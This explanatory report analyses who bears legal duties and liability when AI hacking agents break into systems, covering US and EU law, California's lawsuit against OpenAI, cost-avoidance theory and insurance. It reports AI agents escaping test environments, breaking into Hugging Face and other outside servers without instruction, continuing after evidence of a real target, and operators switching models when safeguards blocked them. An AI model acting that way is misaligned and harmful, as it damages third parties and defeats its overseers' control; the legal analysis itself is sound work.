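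Operators have few duties before harm occurs, apart from the general duty not to break into other people's systems. None of these AI laws requires a security firm to enforce the scope of its work in software, have a person approve risky steps or keep a tamper-evident log. A client that knows about these controls can demand them in the contract.

Target owners, by contrast, often have legal duties. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and water to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. It also covers cloud companies, but it is meant to make them protect their own services and has few rules about what their customers run.

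### Should the duties reach further?

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that Europe puts too much weight on model developers and too little on the organisations that use the models. Someone can turn even a carefully trained model into a weapon. An agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and data it encounters after release, so testing it before sale can't show whether it is safe. They propose rules for agents in operation that would limit what an agent may do, require records of its actions and reports when it goes wrong, and let someone suspend it. They also want oversight of the services that attackers depend on, including access to models, cloud computing and payments.

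Recent attacks give this argument a good deal of support. Neither ARTEX's author nor GitHub had a duty to do anything about the first attacks, and no host's safeguards interfered when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 against Firefox. A law aimed only at Anthropic and OpenAI would not have changed either case.

Legal requirements to supply controls face serious objections, especially on behalf of people who publish code. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who share their work on GitHub or Hugging Face may already face liability under the Act, despite its promise not to interfere with science. Many security tools come from unpaid volunteers, who would rather stop publishing than hire a lawyer, and defenders would then lose those tools. Attackers could also delete any required safeguard from a copy in minutes. EU or California law would also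 have been hard to apply to ARTEX's author.

These objections are much weaker for companies that charge to host open-weight models, because they can screen every request. Requiring them to do so would cost them money and annoy some honest customers. Some attackers would move to hosts in countries without the rule, but others would lose cheap, easy access.

Duties on operators could help with careless firms but wouldn't stop criminals, who are already breaking the law. The law could require companies that sell AI penetration tests to enforce each test's scope on the network and keep a separate log. This would be a modest burden, since several suppliers say they already do both. The OWASP standard could supply the details, though a regulator would first have to arrange for someone other than the supplier to check compliance. Sellers of frameworks could meet a similar duty by shipping safe default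 settings, but for unpaid authors the same measures are better as advice.

The table below lists the duties that apply before harm occurs, under the laws in force or due to take effect by January 2027.

| Party | Assess and reduce hacking risks | Report incidents | Accept outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading hosted model | Required by the EU and California, and by New York and Illinois from 2027 | Required by the same laws, with different deadlines and definitions | EU AI Office now; Illinois audits from 2028; White House audits by promise only |
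| Developer of a leading open-weight model | As above, but the main US duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As above | As above, but no regulator can recall copies |
| Host or reseller of another company's open-weight model | Usually none | Usually none for misuse by customers | Usually none |
| Author of a free framework | None | None | None |
| Seller of a framework | None on misuse in general; may need an export licence | None | Export authorities, for sales abroad |
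| Operator | None specific to AI agents; must have permission to enter a system | None specific to AI agents | Whatever the client's contract provides |
| Cloud or server company | In the EU, must protect its own services | In the EU, significant incidents on its own services | National authorities in the EU |
| Target owner | In the EU, must manage cyber risks if it is in a covered sector | In the EU, significant incidents | National authorities in the EU |

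## Who answers for the damage when an agent breaks in?

Once an agent has done damage, older, more general laws apply to everyone involved, including the framework authors and operators whom the AI laws largely leave out. A prosecutor can charge a person or company with a crime, but has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A victim can sue for compensation, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent itself, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The outcome depends largely on what the people behind the agent intended and knew.

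### When an operator orders a crime

Suppose a thief tells an agent to break into the manufacturer's network and copy its customer records. In the United States the main charge would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law. Its broadest offence has two main parts:

- **Unauthorised access.** The defendant either entered a computer with no right to use it, or had a right to use it and went into files or areas that were off limits.
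- **Intent and knowledge.** The defendant meant to get in. Justice Department policy, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

The thief wanted the break-in and used software to achieve it, so the thief meets both conditions even though the agent chose the flaw and the password. The same is true of the ARTEX operator who set 292 objectives and then left the agents alone. Such people are hard to find, and they may live in countries that won't extradite them.

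Convicting the companies that supplied the thief's tools would be much harder. A person who helps with a crime is generally guilty only if they meant to help with it. Just Security points out that generative AI has so many lawful uses that prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer intended the unlawful ones. The same reasoning protects the author of a free framework, but it would not protect a seller who advertised to ransomware gangs or helped a customer choose victims.

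The manufacturer can also sue the thief under the CFAA, usually only if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the Act rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so the manufacturer couldn't use it to sue a developer over weak safeguards. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling would make it harder to claim that the host aided the thief. The Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the accounts of the group behind it, because offering a service to everyone and doing too little about abuse was not enough to count as aiding the attack. A host that kept serving an account after its own investigators had recognised an attack would be easier to sue.

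### When a permitted test goes astray

When the security firm's agent followed the manufacturer's out-of-date domain record into the dental clinic's server, the access was unauthorised, because only the clinic could permit it. But nobody at the firm knew whose server it was, so a prosecutor would have little chance of proving that the firm knew it lacked permission. The Justice Department also has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research.

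That protection ends when the firm learns the truth. If the clinic calls and the firm lets the agent continue, the firm knows that every later login is unauthorised.

The case is harder when the evidence is in the agent's log and no human has read it. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude continued after it had apparent evidence that its target was a real company. The law is unsettled on whether a model's reasoning can count as its operator's knowledge. If it doesn't, an operator could gain a legal advantage by not reading the logs. US courts limit this advantage by treating people as knowing something if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid finding out. That rule would apply to a firm that ignored repeated warnings, but not to one that was too busy to read the logs.

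The clinic has a better chance in a civil claim for negligence. It would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused its loss by being careless. The firm didn't compare the server's address with the manufacturer's confirmed addresses, which would be good evidence of carelessness, especially since OWASP's standard calls for a scope check before each action. The clinic could also sue the manufacturer, which had permitted an attack on a server it no longer rented. Both defendants might reply that the clinic had protected its login page with a weak password. In most American states, a court that agreed would reduce the clinic's compensation by its share of the blame.

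### When nobody asked for the break-in

According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack is legally difficult because OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly contrasted the attack with earlier AI attacks, in which a malicious person had given the instructions.

Bailey told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such an attack under the current law. Prosecutors would have to show that a person or company intended the unauthorised access, and no human at OpenAI directed or suggested it. Bailey also doubted that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

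Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thinks this defence is getting weaker. Only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, it is hard to call the next one anything less than knowing. By August 11, ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) had listed cases from four organisations.

Kajunju's argument is stronger for some tests than for others. A developer that knows agents sometimes break into other companies is aware of a risk, which the law usually calls recklessness or negligence. The CFAA's main offence requires more, but criminal law often treats people as knowing a result when they are practically certain of it. In AISI's July exercise, agents acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs. A developer that repeated the exercise 122 times without changing anything could hardly claim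 that it expected no more cases, but it would have a much better defence if it had closed the known gaps and was then surprised by a new one.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. If hundreds of employees broke into a rival's servers to pass a company test, the company could face prosecution even if no manager had approved the break-in.

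The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it describes current law less well. A court can attribute an employee's intentions to the company, but the law does not recognise intentions in an AI agent. Ohm himself accepts that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for laws that depend on human intent. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays without anyone having to prove intent or carelessness. He suggested it for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

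Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". He and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The broader SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

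One civil case is already testing whether hacking law covers an attack that nobody asked an agent to make. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group may have to show that it has the right to sue, since the statute gives civil claims to the owners and lessees of the computers or data affected.

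### California's case against OpenAI

California avoided the question of intent by suing under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then ran models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anything connected to the internet,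 and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against it.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting violations by the number of customers misled could make the total far higher. Either way, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably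 matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He also pointed to the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on November 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case is still at an early stage, with no reported ruling.

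The claim about misleading statements looks stronger, because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances with the company's account of how late it noticed the attack. The nuisance claim is less predictable, because the state has to show that attacks on particular systems injured the public. California's courts accepted a similar argument against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer.

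Other states are using consumer law too. In August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to keep its records of the attack and warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. These powers are useful against large developers, which make many public promises about safety, but would be much less useful against the author of a free framework who had promised nothing.

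### Suing the company that supplied the model

A victim who wants compensation has to bring a claim of its own. Against a developer, the usual choices are negligence and product liability.

In a negligence case over an attack that nobody asked the agent to carry out, the victim would argue that a careful developer would have foreseen the break-in and properly closed off its test network. OpenAI's reply to California would be of limited help. A company can defend itself by showing that it was as careful as its competitors, but a court may decide that the whole industry was careless. If every major laboratory has the same problem, each will also find it harder to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.

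Many American courts also don't allow negligence claims for financial losses, such as investigators' fees and lost sales, when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. Most losses from hacking are of this kind, so a company in Hugging Face's position could prove carelessness and still recover little.

Product liability lets a victim claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and lawsuits over chatbots may decide this before a hacking case does. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's suit includes both negligence and strict liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private claim that includes design defect and failure to warn. Even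 if these claims succeed, a hacking victim would still have to show what was defective about a model that did what a criminal asked. The victim's best argument would be that the model lacked a safeguard, but the developer of an open-weight model could reply that the attacker had removed it after release.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, or the company withholds evidence a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

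Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A patient injured when an attack disables a hospital's equipment could claim, but the hospital couldn't claim for its own lost income. The patient may find it easier to claim against the maker of the equipment than the maker of the agent, because poor cybersecurity can itself be a defect. A hacker's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the equipment maker owes the patient.

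Free and open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably cover a volunteer's hacking framework. A company that built the same framework into a paid product would be liable for the framework's defects, and couldn't use the directive to pass the claim back to the volunteer. The exemption is less certain for a company that publishes a model's weights for free and makes money from related services.

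### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Existing law is patchy on who pays for the damage, so it helps to ask who should. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the influential argument that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

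Suppose one penetration test in 200 reaches a stranger's system through an outdated record and causes $300,000 of damage, an average of $1,500 per test. The security firm can prevent almost all of this with an automatic address check that costs $50 per test. The manufacturer could get a similar result by auditing its domain records for $800. The host would have to pay someone $3,000 to read the whole session, which is more than the average damage.

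The firm will buy the $50 check if it is liable. If the host is liable instead, it will be better off accepting the losses and raising its prices, or no longer serving penetration testers, and neither would make the clinic safer.

The cheapest preventer changes with the kind of accident, so the principle doesn't make any one party liable for everything.

| Party | When it is probably the cheapest preventer | When liability would achieve little |
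|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own agents escape from a test it designed badly | An attacker gets past safeguards that experts had tested thoroughly |
| Host | It has recognised an attack and leaves the account open | The attacker splits harmless-looking requests among several hosts |
| Framework author | Unsafe defaults, such as a control panel open to the internet with a known password | The attacker deletes the safeguards from a copy |
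| Operator | The agent leaves its scope because nobody enforced it on the network | The client gave false proof that it owned the target |
| Target owner | The agent uses a default password or a flaw with an available repair | The agent uses a flaw that nobody knew about |

Target owners can sometimes prevent damage more cheaply than anyone else. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system led the attacker towards the plant's controls and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, so they may be unable to afford more demanding precautions that a large company could easily pay for.

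### Where the principle breaks down

An attacker can prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking. But liability doesn't influence someone who expects never to be identified, so courts and lawmakers have to look for another party that could have prevented the attack at a reasonable cost. That may be the host if the attacker used a hosted model, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines, often only the victim is left.

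Liability also has little effect on people who can't pay. Ordering an unpaid author to pay $10 million doesn't give the author the money to compensate victims. A reckless author could also avoid liability by publishing under a false name.

Liability is hardest to assign when an attack has several causes. An attacker may use a stolen key, a free framework, a rented server and a flaw that the victim should have repaired. Each supplier can argue that the attack would have happened without its product, because the attacker would have chosen another model or tool. This is often true. When Anthropic's safeguards interrupted one ARTEX operator, the operator switched to Chinese models. But if every supplier escapes liability with this argument, none has a financial reason to take precautions.

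Suppose an attack costs a company $1 million, and a court finds the attacker 70% responsible, the company 20% and a careless host 10%. Nobody can find the attacker. Under a rule that makes each defendant pay only its own share, the host pays $100,000 and the company bears the other $900,000. Under joint liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, the host could owe $800,000, everything but the company's own 20%. The host would pay that much because it has money, although it could have prevented only part of the harm.

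### Contracts and insurance

The parties can settle some of this in advance. The manufacturer could promise in its contract that it controls every address in the scope, and agree to cover the security firm's losses if it doesn't. The firm could promise to enforce the scope on the network and keep a separate log. Without waiting for a court, terms like these can put the cost on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Hosts can shift costs too. OpenAI, for example, makes Daybreak customers who break its terms cover the resulting claims against it.

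A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The clinic never accepted a limit on the firm's liability, so it can sue for its full loss. A contract can decide whether the firm or the manufacturer ultimately pays, but that does little for the clinic if neither has the money.

Insurance can fill that gap. A firm that sells penetration tests can buy professional liability cover, which pays when its mistakes harm others. A target owner can buy cyber insurance, which typically pays to investigate an attack, restore systems and notify customers. Insurers can also require precautions. Many already ask applicants whether they use multi-factor login, and they could ask a security firm whether its agents run behind a network rule. The firm would then have a financial reason to install one before an accident happens.

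Insurance for attacks by agents may have important gaps. Policies usually exclude crimes that the customer commits on purpose. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Some American insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a firm can't assume its existing policy covers its agent. Insurers also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time. A hacking agent that exploited one flaw in thousands of companies within a week would undermine that assumption, and insurers might then raise prices or cap payouts.

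Governments could make insurance compulsory for companies that sell AI penetration tests. That would protect the clinic from a firm with no money, but not from an anonymous thief. Many countries make motor insurers pay into a fund for victims of untraceable drivers. A levy on companies that host AI models could finance a similar fund for hacking victims, but it would give a host no reason to be more careful unless hosts with worse records had to pay more.
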